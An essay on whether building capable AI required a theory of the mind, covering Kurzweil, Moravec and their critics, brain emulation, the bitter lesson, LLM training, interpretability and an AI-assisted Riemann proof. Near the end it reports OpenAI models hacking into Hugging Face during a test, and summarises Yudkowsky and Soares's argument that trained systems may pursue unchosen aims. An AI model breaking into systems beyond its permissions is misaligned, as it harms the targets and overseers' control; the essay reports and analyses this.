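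The estimate has done well as a forecast about hardware. Moravec expected cheap machines to reach 100 million MIPS in the 2020s, and a graphics card costing around $2,000 now does roughly 100 trillion basic arithmetic operations a second. But IBM's Blue Gene/L supercomputer passed that speed in 2005, and nobody knew how to make it think. Moravec had predicted that owners would not waste a machine worth tens of millions of dollars on imitating one person. That explanation looks weak now that companies spend billions on computers for AI, because they would surely have paid for a supercomputer in 2005 if anyone had known what software to run on it.

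He had a better argument for the importance of hardware. Between 1960 and 1990 computers became a hundred thousand times more powerful, but AI researchers, short of money, kept working on machines of about 1 MIPS, which he compared to an insect's brain. Their failures in those years were therefore poor evidence that their ideas were wrong. He also expected programs to learn most of their content from examples, so their makers would need to know less.

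### Does software keep up?

In 2000, Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist who helped create virtual reality, attacked believers' reliance on hardware. In Edge's *One Half a Manifesto*, he accepts that processors improve exponentially, but says programmers have not learned to write much better software as computers get faster. His example is a program that indexed the files on his laptop, which took an hour around 1990 but all night ten years later, even though his laptop was by then far faster.

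One cause is that the computing time many tasks need grows faster than the data they handle. If a task takes time proportional to the square of the data, then processing a thousand times more data on a computer that is a thousand times faster takes a thousand times as long as before. Lanier's other cause is what he calls brittleness, meaning that software breaks where a natural system would adapt. Large programs also pile up old code that fits badly with the new. He mocks the hope that artificial evolution will fix these problems, since a decade of research on it had done nothing for software in general.

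In *One Half of an Argument*, Kurzweil (2001) replied by comparing the price and performance of speech recognition software. In 1985, $5,000 bought a program that knew 1,000 words and needed three hours of training. By 2001, $50 bought one that knew 100,000 words and needed five minutes. He estimated that programmers' productivity doubles about every six years, while the computing power a dollar buys doubles every year.

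These numbers show that Lanier was too gloomy, as he partly admitted when he conceded that speech recognition and translation had improved. But they also support his main point. A forecast that depends on both productivity and computing power has to follow the slower one. Over thirty years, productivity that doubles every six years grows by a factor of 32, while computing power that doubles every year grows by a factor of about a billion.

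Kurzweil also answered that programmers could copy the software of intelligence from the brain rather than invent it.

### The plan to copy the brain

Kurzweil laid out "a specific game plan" in which scientists would scan the brain in ever finer detail, model its types of neuron, and work out what each of its several hundred regions computes. Engineers would then improve the brain's methods and run them on much faster hardware. In 2001 he considered thirty years a conservative estimate for modelling all the regions in detail. His favourite example was the work of Lloyd Watts, who had modelled more than a dozen regions that process sound. When Watts attached his model to a speech recogniser, the combined system could pick out one speaker against background noise.

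The plan works only if the brain is simple enough to understand, and Kurzweil argued from the genome that it is:

1. The human genome has about three billion letters. Each is one of four, so it carries two bits, and the total comes to about 800 million bytes.
2. Much of this is repetition. In 2010 Kurzweil put the compressed size at about 50 million bytes.
3. About half of that concerns the brain. According to the account in Gizmodo's *Ray Kurzweil does not understand the brain*, he equated the remaining 25 million bytes with a million lines of code.
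4. The brain's initial design is therefore no more complicated than a large commercial program.

An adult brain contains far more information than the compressed genome. Naming one neuron among 100 billion takes about 37 bits, so a list of where 100 trillion connections lead would be roughly nine million times as long as that genome. Kurzweil knew this and reasoned that the genome can't contain such a list and must instead describe a process, in which growth starts partly at random, repeats the same patterns many times and then adapts to experience.

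### Myers and the missing baseline

P. Z. Myers, a developmental biologist, objected to inferring a simple brain from a small genome. He wrote that the genome is a set of molecular tools with conditional logic attached, and that the brain's design arises during development, as cells interact in ways that biologists mostly do not understand. In a second post, *Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain* (2010), Myers compared Kurzweil's argument to counting the transistors in an Intel processor and announcing that operating systems and computer games must be simple too.

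Kurzweil replied that he had never proposed decoding the genome to find out how the brain works, and had meant only to answer people who said a comparable system would need trillions of lines of code. In a passage reproduced in Skepticblog's *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010), he says that the genome limits how much information a brain contains before it interacts with its surroundings. He also noted that the cerebellum, which helps control movement, repeats one module of four neuron types about ten billion times, and he thought the cortex repeats a more complex module about a billion times.

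On the narrow question of information, Kurzweil has the better case. Very little of a newborn's brain structure comes from outside the fertilised egg and the womb, whereas the games on a computer come from outside its processor. If somebody had a perfect simulation of chemistry, the genome and a description of one cell would be nearly enough to grow a brain in it. But the genome's small size does not limit how long it takes to understand what the genome produces. The gene for a protein may fit on a page, yet biologists needed about fifty years to learn to predict most proteins' shapes from such sequences.

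Kurzweil's claim about the cortex was also less certain than he made it sound. Marcus, Marblestone and Dean (2014), in *The atoms of neural computation*, reported that neuroscientists still disagreed about whether the cortex consists of one circuit repeated many times. Myers accepted that cortical neurons resemble one another but said that each is unique and that the differences matter.

Kurzweil said that knowledge of the brain was growing exponentially. Myers's best objection was that Kurzweil gave no measure of how much people knew, how much they needed to know, or how fast they were learning it. Kurzweil liked to compare the task to sequencing the genome, which biologists finished on schedule after completing only a ten-thousandth of it in a year. They could calculate that fraction because they knew how many letters the genome had, but nobody can say what fraction of the brain people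 have understood.

In 2005 Kurzweil wrote that the resolution of scanners for living brains was doubling every year by volume. At that rate, resolution would improve a millionfold in twenty years, or a hundredfold in each direction. If scanners could resolve one millimetre in 2005, they should have been able to resolve a hundredth of a millimetre by 2025, about the width of a neuron's cell body. The best research scanners resolve only a few tenths of a millimetre in a living person.

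### The complexity brake

Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, was a sceptic with ties to brain research, having paid for a large research institute in Seattle. In October 2011 he and the computer scientist Mark Greaves published an article called "The Singularity Isn't Near". According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, they argued that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware, and that there are three ways to get it: understand the brain scientifically, duplicate a brain, or create something equivalent from scratch. They thought the first was unlikely to succeed by 2045, because science would have to speed up enormously.

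Allen and Greaves thought that each discovery in brain science uncovers more work, whereas under Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns each discovery makes the next one easier. The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes their account of this "complexity brake", which holds that the more closely scientists look at the brain, the more variation they find and the harder it becomes to understand.

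They also doubted that copying the brain would be a shortcut. A complete diagram of a bird's anatomy would not be enough to simulate its flight, they wrote, because the engineer also has to know how the parts work together. They thought AI written from scratch remained narrow and brittle. For example, a program that plays excellent chess can't apply that skill to anything else.

Kurzweil (2011), in *Kurzweil responds*, complained that Allen had cited only an essay from 2001 and seemed not to have read the 2005 book. He repeated the genome argument that the brain's circuits can't all be unique because the genome is far too small to specify each one separately. Against the charge that software stagnates, he cited a benchmark in production planning. Computers solved it 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988, and better algorithms accounted for a factor of 43,000, compared with 1,000 for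 faster processors. The case is striking, but a planning problem has an exact definition and a correct answer, so improvements are much easier to find than in a theory of thought.

Brain research from 2011 to 2023 gave Allen and Greaves some support, because excellent new data did not make the brain look simpler. Kurzweil wrote in 2001 of hundreds of types of neuron. In 2023 researchers at Allen's institute published an atlas of the mouse brain that lists more than 5,000 types of cell. A longer list doesn't prove that the brain's methods are complicated, since many types may do similar jobs.

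### A chip on the dissecting table

In 2017 the neuroscientists Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording asked whether more data would lead to understanding. They tested their field's standard methods on something people already understand completely, the MOS 6502 processor. This chip has 3,510 transistors and was used in the Apple I and, in a close variant, the Atari games console. Enthusiasts had photographed it in fine detail and simulated every transistor and wire, so Jonas and Kording had a perfect wiring diagram and could record all the chip's activity, which nobody can do with a mammal's brain.

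The researchers treated three games that the processor ran, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as its behaviour. They then disabled each transistor in turn, as neuroscientists damage parts of an animal's brain to see what it can no longer do. Some transistors were necessary for one game and not for the others. The usual reasoning would wrongly conclude that a transistor needed only for *Donkey Kong* is specific to that game. Each transistor is part of a simple circuit, such as one for adding numbers, which one game happens to need at a moment when the others don't.

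Other methods did little better. Some transistors seemed to respond to the brightness of a point on the screen, as neurons in the visual system do, but this did not help explain how the chip works. A statistical search for patterns in the whole chip's activity found the clock signal that synchronizes its parts. But none of the methods revealed the chip's basic operation, which is to fetch instructions from memory and carry them out one after another.

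Methods that fail on a microprocessor might work better on brain tissue, where damage has gradual effects. The experiment still shows that complete data and standard methods can leave a researcher without an explanation. The result is less damaging to the idea of copying a brain, because the simulation that Jonas and Kording used was itself an emulation, which the enthusiasts had made from photographs of the chip. The emulation ran the games perfectly. To build it, the enthusiasts needed to know how a transistor behaves and how the transistors were connected, but they did not need a theory of how the chip ran *Donkey Kong*.

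### From worm to mouse

Whole brain emulation would apply the same method to a nervous system, and scientists have been working up from small animals.

| Animal | Neurons | Largest wiring map | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 302 | Whole nervous system (1986) | Partial models of brain and body |
| Fruit fly | About 140,000 in the brain | Whole adult brain (2024) | Whole brain, with simplified neurons |
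| Mouse | About 70 million | One cubic millimetre, about 1/500 of the brain (2025) | Whole cortex, with approximate wiring |
| Human | About 86 billion | One cubic millimetre, about a millionth of the brain (2024) | No emulation |

The critics' best evidence is the roundworm C. elegans. Biologists have had its wiring diagram for forty years, and no simulation yet does everything that a living worm does. A map of connections doesn't show how strong they are, or always show whether one neuron excites or quiets another. In 2023 researchers at Princeton stimulated the worm's neurons one at a time and watched how the others responded. The signals often differed from what the wiring predicted, partly because neurons also release chemicals that reach cells they are not connected to.

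Simulations of the fly have worked better than this would suggest. In 2024 Philip Shiu and his colleagues simulated the whole fly brain from its wiring diagram, giving every neuron the same simple electrical properties. When they activated the simulated neurons that detect sugar, the activity spread to the neurons that make a fly extend its mouthparts. Experiments on living flies confirmed most of the model's predictions about feeding and grooming. Kurzweil had said that a working model can leave out most of the detail inside neurons, and for these behaviours he appears to be right. In March 2026 the company Eon Systems connected a model of this kind to a simulated fly body that walked, groomed and fed, though separate software controlled the movements of its legs.

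In 1979 Francis Crick, who helped to discover the structure of DNA, said it was useless to ask for such things as the exact wiring of a cubic millimetre of brain and the firing of all its neurons. In April 2025 a consortium of American laboratories published something close to that from a mouse. They had recorded about 75,000 neurons while the mouse watched videos, then cut the tissue into more than 25,000 slices and traced half a billion connections. The data fill 1.6 million gigabytes. At the same rate, a whole mouse brain would fill about 800 million gigabytes, and a human brain more than two thousand times that amount.

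Later in 2025 Allen's institute and Japanese researchers simulated a whole mouse cortex, with almost ten million neurons, on the supercomputer Fugaku. They based the wiring on general data about mouse brains, so the simulation does not copy any particular mouse's brain or reproduce its memories or skills.

Predictions in this field have a poor record. In 2009 the neuroscientist Henry Markram said that a simulation of the human brain was possible within ten years. The European Union backed a project based on his vision, which ran from 2013 to 2023 and produced useful atlases and software but no simulated human brain. Kurzweil's thirty-year forecast for the regional models ends in 2031, and nothing in the table suggests that neuroscientists will meet that date.

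### Mistaking a start for a road

Other critics focused less on the brain than on the programs that believers cited as proof of progress. Hubert Dreyfus began this line of attack. His RAND Corporation report *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965) described the same pattern in each area of AI he examined: an early success, then confident predictions, then unexpected difficulty.

Dreyfus's favourite case was chess. In 1957 Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be world champion within ten years. The next year Simon and two colleagues described their own chess program, which lost its last official game, in October 1960, to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves. The cyberneticist W. R. Ashby praised a geometry program for finding a proof that, he said, the greatest mathematicians had missed for 2,000 years. Dreyfus found that the proof concerned an elementary property of triangles and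 that historians credit it to Pappus, around AD 300. An early dictionary program persuaded many researchers that a working translation system was close, and American agencies then spent about $16 million on translation in ten years.

The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel had explained that machine translation went wrong because the many problems researchers solved quickly were the simplest ones, and the few that remained were very hard. In *A History of First Step Fallacies*, Dreyfus (2012) credits Bar-Hillel with naming the first-step fallacy, the belief that an early success is the first part of a continuous road to the goal, and applies it to the singularity. He writes that someone who climbs a hill has no assurance of reaching the sky by continuing.

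Of his two main examples, computer chess did progress continuously, though it took longer than Simon expected. Deep Blue searched through moves and countermoves as the early programs had, but it scored positions better and, by Moravec's account, examined about ten million times as many. In translation, however, researchers got good results only after they replaced dictionaries and hand-written rules with programs that learn from translated texts. The fallacy is a good reason to distrust forecasts based on early success, but it can't show that progress will stop. Dreyfus overreached in 2012 when he wrote that there was no reason to think AI was making progress.

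The AI researcher Drew McDermott thought his colleagues were deceiving themselves with the names they chose. In his 1976 paper "Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity" he described programmers who label part of a program UNDERSTAND and then assume that it understands. He suggested renaming it G0034 and seeing whether anyone could still be convinced. His best example was the General Problem Solver, another of Simon's programs, which solved puzzles about getting missionaries and cannibals across a river. McDermott thought people would have been much less excited about it if it had a duller name that described how it searched. His test is fair to both sides, because a program passes if its work is still impressive under the name G0034.

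The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell brought these objections together in "Why AI Is Harder Than We Think" (2021). She listed four fallacies:

1. Success at a narrow task is a step towards general intelligence. This is the first-step fallacy.
2. What is easy for people is easy for machines, and what is hard for people is hard for machines.
3. A program or test named after a human ability really involves that ability. This is McDermott's point, and Mitchell applied it to benchmarks with "understanding" or "reading comprehension" in their names.
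4. Intelligence is all in the brain, so a machine could have it without a body, emotions or a social life.

Some believers are guilty of all four, but Moravec avoided the second. He is known for observing that adult reasoning is easier for machines than the perception and movement of a small child. In 1998 he compared human abilities to a landscape that a flood of computing power would slowly cover, with arithmetic in the lowlands, chess in the foothills, and walking and social life on the peaks. Machines have since gained abilities largely in that order. This counts against the argument that a machine must master the physical world before it can reason, since AI now does research mathematics while household robots still struggle with laundry.

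Rodney Brooks, who built robots at MIT and co-founded the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, made that argument for many years. In 1991 he complained that AI researchers gave their programs a tidy description of the world, when producing that description from raw sensation was most of the problem. He later warned against inferring a machine's general competence from one performance. When a person correctly describes a photograph of people playing frisbee in a park, we can assume they know what a frisbee is for, roughly how far one flies and that it isn't food. A program may produce the same description without having any of this knowledge.

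He believes that intelligent machines are possible and disputes only how soon they will come. In 2018 he published a list of dated predictions, one of which was that no robot would seem as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog before 2048. His warning about performance is still useful, but it has lost some force now that programs answer the follow-up questions too.

Nick Szabo, a computer scientist best known for his early work on digital money, questioned in 2011 whether there was a general intelligence to build. He wrote that machines had been taking over one mental task at a time for centuries, beginning with arithmetic on mechanical calculators, then logic, bookkeeping and typesetting. In his account, each task had its own period of rapid growth, but there was no such period for intelligence as a whole. He expected this to continue because modern economies reward specialisation.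 He thought specialised machines would easily beat a general mind in the market even if somebody built one.

Szabo's reasoning was sensible, but his prediction has mostly failed. Businesses now buy general models that write code, translate and draft contracts, and these models have displaced many programs built for only one of those jobs. Specialised programs still do better where the task is narrow and exact, as in chess. Szabo also argued that learning programs would make no progress without accurate simulations to practise in, which don't exist for most of the real world. He did not foresee how much they could learn from text people had already written.

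### Two claims in one accusation

Critics who accuse believers of hubris make two claims that need different evidence. The first is that believers had no adequate theory of how minds work, and the second is that nobody can build a capable machine without one.

The believers' own writings show that they lacked a theory of the mind, and several of them said so. Good called his subassembly theory speculative, and in 1985 Solomonoff was still waiting for a general theory of problem solving. Kurzweil wrote in 2005 that most AI research had proceeded without detailed models of the brain because the tools for making them were too crude. The young Yudkowsky was an exception. Kurzweil's mistake was to predict when people would understand the brain, as if that understanding would advance as predictably as computer chips.

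Believers disagreed about whether someone building a machine mind needs a theory of how minds work. In the reply to Allen quoted in Overcoming Bias' *Kurzweil Rejects Ems*, Kurzweil denies that he would simulate a brain without knowing what it does: "We do need to understand in detail how individual types of neurons work". On this point he was closer to Allen than to many of his own admirers. Robin Hanson, commenting on the reply, expected understanding to come slowly, so he preferred emulation, which he thought could work without it. Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, went further, saying that the singularity "does not require understanding" at all, since people can scan and simulate systems that they can't explain.

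Lanier had noticed and disliked the same attitude among programmers in 2000. Many of the AI researchers he spoke to hoped that software would evolve to do what they wanted, and no longer cared how it might work. He thought they were abandoning the Enlightenment, though he admitted that cultures based on craft can produce plenty of useful technology. Deep learning, in which a network adjusts itself to examples, may now have produced capable machines that their makers can't explain. If so, builders did not need a theory of mind, and Myers can still be right about how little anyone knows of the brain.

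## Did building capable AI require understanding minds?

Machines now prove famous theorems, although nobody has a theory of how minds work. Critics who said that builders would need such a theory to produce capable machines were therefore wrong. A theory may still be needed to explain those machines, predict what they will do or control them, but the evidence on that is much less settled.

### The reply from evolution

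Long before these machines existed, believers had a reply to the critics in the argument from evolution that Chalmers used. The argument is that natural selection produced the human brain without any understanding, so a process can produce a mind without a theory of one.

Evolution shows that a blind process can produce minds, but not that people could repeat it. In *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom estimated that a computer would need to perform between 10^31 and 10^44 operations a second to replay the evolution of nervous systems in a year, which he thought would be out of reach even after another century of Moore's law. He and the researcher Carl Shulman had pointed out in 2012 that Earth is a biased sample, because even if minds evolve on only one planet in a trillion, everyone who asks how likely that is lives on one of those planets.

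Deep learning turned out to need far less computation than Bostrom estimated for simulating evolution. His lower figure comes to about 3 × 10^38 operations over a year. By outside estimates, the largest training runs of 2025 used around 5 × 10^26, roughly 600 billion times fewer. Natural selection works on random changes, whereas a training program calculates which way to adjust every number in the network. Language models also learn from text that people wrote, so they start with the output of minds that had already evolved. Their builders didn't need a theory of the mind, but they did need an enormous amount of this text.

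### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton helped to found reinforcement learning, in which programs learn from rewards. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), he argues that AI researchers made the same mistake for seventy years. They built their own knowledge into their programs, which pleased them and helped at first. Then progress levelled off, and simpler methods that used far more computing power overtook their programs.

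Sutton concludes from the history of AI that "building in how we think we think does not work in the long run". In chess, many researchers tried to program a human understanding of the game. When Deep Blue won in 1997 by searching on a massive scale, they objected that people don't play that way. The same thing happened in Go twenty years later, with programs that combined search with learning from games against themselves. In a speech recognition contest in the 1970s, statistical programs beat programs that used knowledge of words, speech sounds and the vocal tract. Vision researchers once wrote programs to look for edges and cylinders, but networks that learn what to look for now do much better.

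Sutton chose the examples, and each has a clear measure of success, which makes it easy for a machine to learn by trial and error. The winning systems also contain some human knowledge. He notes that vision networks still use convolution, which applies the same detector to every part of an image. The Japanese engineer Kunihiko Fukushima took that idea in about 1980 from studies of the visual cortex in cats, and the artificial neuron began in 1943 as a crude model of a nerve cell. Brain science therefore supplied the artificial neuron and a hint about how to connect neurons, but nothing close to a theory of thought.

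Sutton is not sure that language models fit his lesson. In 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that they use computing on a massive scale but also take in a great deal of human knowledge. He questions how far this method can go, but that doesn't support the critics, because nobody had to understand the knowledge to put it into the models.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett had noticed the change by 2015, when he wrote in *The Singularity—an Urban Legend?* that recent breakthroughs came largely from "turning away from (what we thought we understood about) human thought processes". He recalled that early researchers had separated artificial intelligence, which would get a job done by any available means, from cognitive simulation, which would copy human thought, mistakes included. Many of the critics were judging artificial intelligence by the standards of cognitive simulation. Dennett did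 not side with the believers, though, as his title suggests.

### What the builders choose

The training of a large language model shows how little its builders specify. Meta, for example, published the details of how it trained the largest version of Llama 3.1, which it released in 2024.

1. Engineers choose the network's structure. This one has 126 layers and 405 billion adjustable weights, which start out random.
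2. They collect text, in this case about 15 trillion tokens. A token is a word or a piece of one.
3. A program feeds the network a stretch of text, and the network gives a probability to every possible next token.
4. The program scores the result by its loss, L = −ln p, where p is the probability that the network gave to the token that actually came next. If p was 10 percent, the loss is 2.30. If it was 50 percent, the loss is 0.69.
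5. The program calculates how the loss would change if each weight rose slightly, and moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss.
6. It repeats the last three steps until it has worked through the text.

The fifth step, known as gradient descent, fits on one line:

new w = w − η × ∂L/∂w

Here w is a weight, ∂L/∂w is how fast the loss rises as w increases, and η is a small number that sets the step size. Developers then continue training with different scores. They reward answers that people rate highly, and solutions to mathematics or programming problems that a computer can check.

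This procedure includes nothing about grammar, prime numbers or how to plan an argument. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, has published a small working version in about 600 lines of code. The code is easy to read, but Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute stress in *Why does gradient descent matter?* that it is only the machinery that produces the AI. The AI itself consists of the weights, which nobody wrote. Dario Amodei makes the same distinction when he quotes his co-founder Chris Olah's remark that these systems are "grown more than they are built".

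The builders still need a great deal of skill. They have learned from thousands of experiments which text to use, how large to make the steps and how to stop a training run from going wrong. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard to Understand* (2025), the Harvard researcher Martin Wattenberg compares their work to growing a tomato plant. The gardener plants the seed, waters it and weeds around it, "but how on earth does that tomato plant work?" In 1950, Turing had already allowed for a working machine that its own engineers could not describe.

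### What came out

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 questions that specialists in many disciplines wrote to be too hard for AI. In the paper that introduced it in January 2025, the best model scored 8 percent. Claude Fable 5 later reached 53 percent, then the highest score on record, even though it refused to answer 9 percent of the questions, according to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 74.2 percent for Fable 5.2 with access to tools such as web search. The tools make an exact comparison difficult, but they can't account for most of the rise.

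The Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had been trying to prove since 1859, is a more famous test. It concerns the points where a certain function equals zero, which govern how the prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had developed with Claude in about six weeks. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* (2026) reports that two groups of Lean specialists checked it overnight and declared "full confidence" in it.

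Alpöge chose the general approach, but he says Claude far surpassed him in the later stages. He doesn't yet understand all the arguments in his own proof, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). The Fields medallist James Maynard says in International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that no human yet fully understands it. People can therefore be sure the proof is correct without being able to explain it or how the machine found it.

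This result did not require a theory of mathematical insight. Claude learned from mathematics that people had written, and Alpöge's files depend on a library of Lean proofs that people had spent years building. Mathematics is also unusually well suited to this kind of training because a computer can check the answers. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* raises the possibility that such a machine could still struggle to plan a wedding.

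A critic can still argue that the remaining human abilities will require a theory of how the mind works, and this may be true of some of them. But earlier sceptics who named an ability that machines would lack were often wrong, and a critic who makes this argument now should be able to say which ability needs such a theory when research mathematics did not.

### Hofstadter changes his mind

Some critics answer that none of these machines is a mind, so nobody has yet built a mind without a theory of how minds work. Dennett called such systems "basically clueless in almost all regards". Riemer and Peter object that a finished model doesn't learn from what it does. These points may be right, and if so, building a mind could still require understanding minds. But that claim would then imply much less about what machines can do. It was supposed to show that machines would not do expert intellectual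 work for a long time, and they now do such work whether or not they have minds.

Douglas Hofstadter once held a strong version of the critics' view. "Deep Blue plays very good chess—so what?" he asks in Longreads' *The Man Who Would Teach Machines to Think*. He considered that kind of AI a diversion because people had learned nothing from Deep Blue about how Kasparov sees a chessboard. In Quartz's *Q&A*, he denied that current AI was intelligent at all.

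In Amy Jo Kim's 2023 interview *Doug Hofstadter*, Hofstadter says he used to think it would take hundreds of years to build anything even remotely like a human mind. He now thought machines might eclipse people in five years or in twenty, and found the prospect terrifying. His reasons go back to a program he wrote in the 1960s, which produced grammatical sentences by choosing words at random. He decided that its words meant nothing because they didn't track anything in the world. ChatGPT's words increasingly did, he thought, despite blunders such as a "proof" that 3n + 1 is always odd (if n is 1, it is 4). If the words have meaning, he reasoned, there are ideas behind them, and therefore some thinking and some degree of consciousness.

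He also wondered whether the human mind was less mysterious than he had believed when he wrote his books. He had never expected depth from a network in which signals travel in only one direction. Signals do travel that way while the network produces a single token, but the program then feeds each token back into the network, so a long answer involves a loop.

Hofstadter's reversal is striking because it went against his hopes and his life's work. *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI* reports that he had been saying similar things in private since at least 2014, so the change was less sudden than it looks. His original point about Deep Blue counts against part of his new view. If a machine can play chess without showing how people play, a machine can write good prose without showing that the human mind is simple. The success of language models is strong evidence about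 what machines can do, but much weaker evidence about brains.

### Looking inside

Interpretability researchers try to work out what the numbers inside a network do. The engineers of Deep Blue could have explained the meaning of every number in it, as Yudkowsky and Soares point out in *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?* Nobody can do this for a language model. In 2023 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz told the British parliament that recent advances had "resolved" the problem, but one of its partners later admitted this wasn't true.

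Yudkowsky and Soares also describe a success in explaining a model's mistake. Language models used to treat 9.11 as larger than 9.9. In 2024 the research lab Transluce examined a small model while it made this mistake, and found strong activity in parts of the network associated with dates, Bible verses and the attacks of 11 September. In a calendar or a Bible, 9.11 does come after 9.9. When the researchers suppressed that activity, the model gave the right answer.

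Such successes were rare. Many neurons, the network's basic units, seemed to respond to several unrelated things. The standard example is a neuron in an image-recognition network that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers concluded that networks save space by packing unrelated concepts into the same neurons, and they trained additional networks to separate them. By 2024 and 2025 this approach had run into problems. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far*, teams that mapped the same model got different results, and a feature that seemed to mean "God" might respond to anything vaguely religious or awe-inspiring.

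Nick Cammarata, who had helped to establish the standard view, rejected it in October 2026. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he writes that he looked again at the pictures of cats and cars, wondered for a few seconds what they had in common, and saw that the neuron detects V shapes. He calls the positive and negative sides of a neuron's output its "poles". He estimates that about 90 percent of the poles in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job and another 7 percent have two related jobs. He doesn't yet understand 2 to 4 percent.

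In 2023 Cammarata's project at OpenAI could interpret only 1.7 percent of neurons. The jump to 90 percent is not a like-for-like comparison, as the blogger Zvi notes in *I Can See Everything*, because the 2023 figure is for GPT-2 XL, an older and smaller model. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that when Cammarata returned to that model with modern AI tools, he found one main meaning in about 70 percent of a random sample of 500 neurons. That is still a huge improvement, but some of it may come from a looser idea of what counts as one meaning, a complaint that Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, has made about the essay.

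In November, Cammarata's colleagues tested the idea more strictly in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). They had AI agents write a short description of each neuron they studied in a newer Qwen model. Another AI then used the description to judge whether the neuron would respond to a passage, and was right 95 percent of the time. But the comparison passages were random text, which is easier to rule out than a near miss. Deleting the weakest 92 percent of neuron activity in the parts they tested raised the model's loss by only 2.9 percent.

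*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined what neurons contribute to the output. In about 1 percent or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron adds the name "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for John the Ripper, a password-cracking program. To someone who studies only the inputs that activate it, this neuron seems to mix unrelated concepts, but its effect is the same each time.

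Larger models are harder to explain in one respect. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai measured 23 open models and found that larger ones need a smaller share of their neurons for each token, but a much larger number of them. The largest Gemma 3 model needs about twenty times as many as the smallest. Even if every neuron had a clear label, somebody would still have to work out what thousands of them do together. Jonas and Kording met this difficulty with their microprocessor, and Nanda worries about it too. He calls the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability" in International Business Times' *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*.

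Some research looks beyond single neurons. A team from Yale, Johns Hopkins, New York University and Microsoft found that language models store words together with their roles, such as who acts and who is acted upon, although nobody had built this in, The Insider reports. When a model had to calculate −2 + 3 × −4, the researchers replaced its internal representation of the 3 with that of an 8, and it answered −34 instead of −14. Across 31 kinds of edit, the answer changed as they expected 90.3 percent of the time, according to Techno-Science's *Forschende untersuchen das Gehirn einer KI und manipulieren ihre Antwort*. The older school of AI may have been right that thought requires this kind of structure, and wrong only in believing that engineers had to build it in.

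Yudkowsky and Soares guessed that interpretability was between a fiftieth and a five-thousandth of the way to where it needs to be. Their guess, made before Cammarata's essay, has the same fault that Myers found in Kurzweil's forecasts about the brain, because nobody has measured the whole distance. The results of 2026 make it much less likely that the inner workings of AI models are too tangled to understand, but they are still far from explaining how Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis.

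### Predicting what a model will do

Developers are good at predicting one thing, a model's average loss. It falls smoothly as they use more computing:

L(C) = aC^(−b) + c

C is the amount of computing used in training, and c is the loss that would remain with unlimited computing. Researchers find the constants a, b and c by training small models. OpenAI used a curve of this form to accurately predict GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth as much computing.

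But average loss doesn't show which abilities a model will have. On 10 August 2026 Anthropic reported in *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* that Claude had failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis but had "unexpectedly made strides" on a related problem. Scientific American reported that week, in *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem*, that the hypothesis was no closer to being solved, but the proof came three months later. Vinge had expected such machines to surprise the people who built them, and he was right about individual abilities.

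Small changes in how people use a model can matter for reasons nobody knows. The mathematician Javier Gómez-Serrano and his colleagues tried AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, on 67 problems, and it improved on the best known solution to 23 of them. It seemed to work better when they included encouragement such as "You can do this". "We don't know why," Gómez-Serrano says in Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026).

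Conduct is harder to predict than ability. OpenAI did not foresee that its models would break into Hugging Face during a test in July 2026, and it called the break-in "unprecedented" (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators of such cases to ask whether particular training runs encouraged the misconduct or whether it emerged unexpectedly. Engineers who had written a system's rules by hand could usually answer that question by reading the rules.

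### Ignorance changes sides

Sceptics such as Paul Allen took people's ignorance about minds as a sign that superintelligence was far off. Yudkowsky and Soares start from much the same ignorance, but argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that people can build superintelligence without understanding it but can't reliably control what they build that way. In a passage that Lawfare quotes, they write that if anyone builds superintelligence with methods like today's, "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die".

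Yudkowsky and Soares base their argument on how training works. Gradient descent rewards behaviour, and many different sets of internal aims could produce the same good behaviour during training. Developers don't choose among them and can't yet tell which one they got. The difference may show only later, when the system is more powerful or its situation is new. Their main illustration is evolution. Natural selection favoured people who passed on their genes, but people went on to invent contraception. On this reading, evolution shows that a blind process can produce minds, and also that those minds may not want what the process selected for.

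The analogy is limited because natural selection can't look inside a brain, notice a problem and go back, whereas developers can test a model, retrain it and increasingly inspect it. It also gives little support to the certainty in the book's title, because a system whose aims nobody chose might have harmless ones. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that very few possible aims would allow people to survive. A machine that competently pursues a harmful aim is dangerous whether or not it understands anything, so the objection that these systems aren't really minds doesn't help much here. Dennett had the opposite fear, that people would give authority to machines not competent enough to have it.

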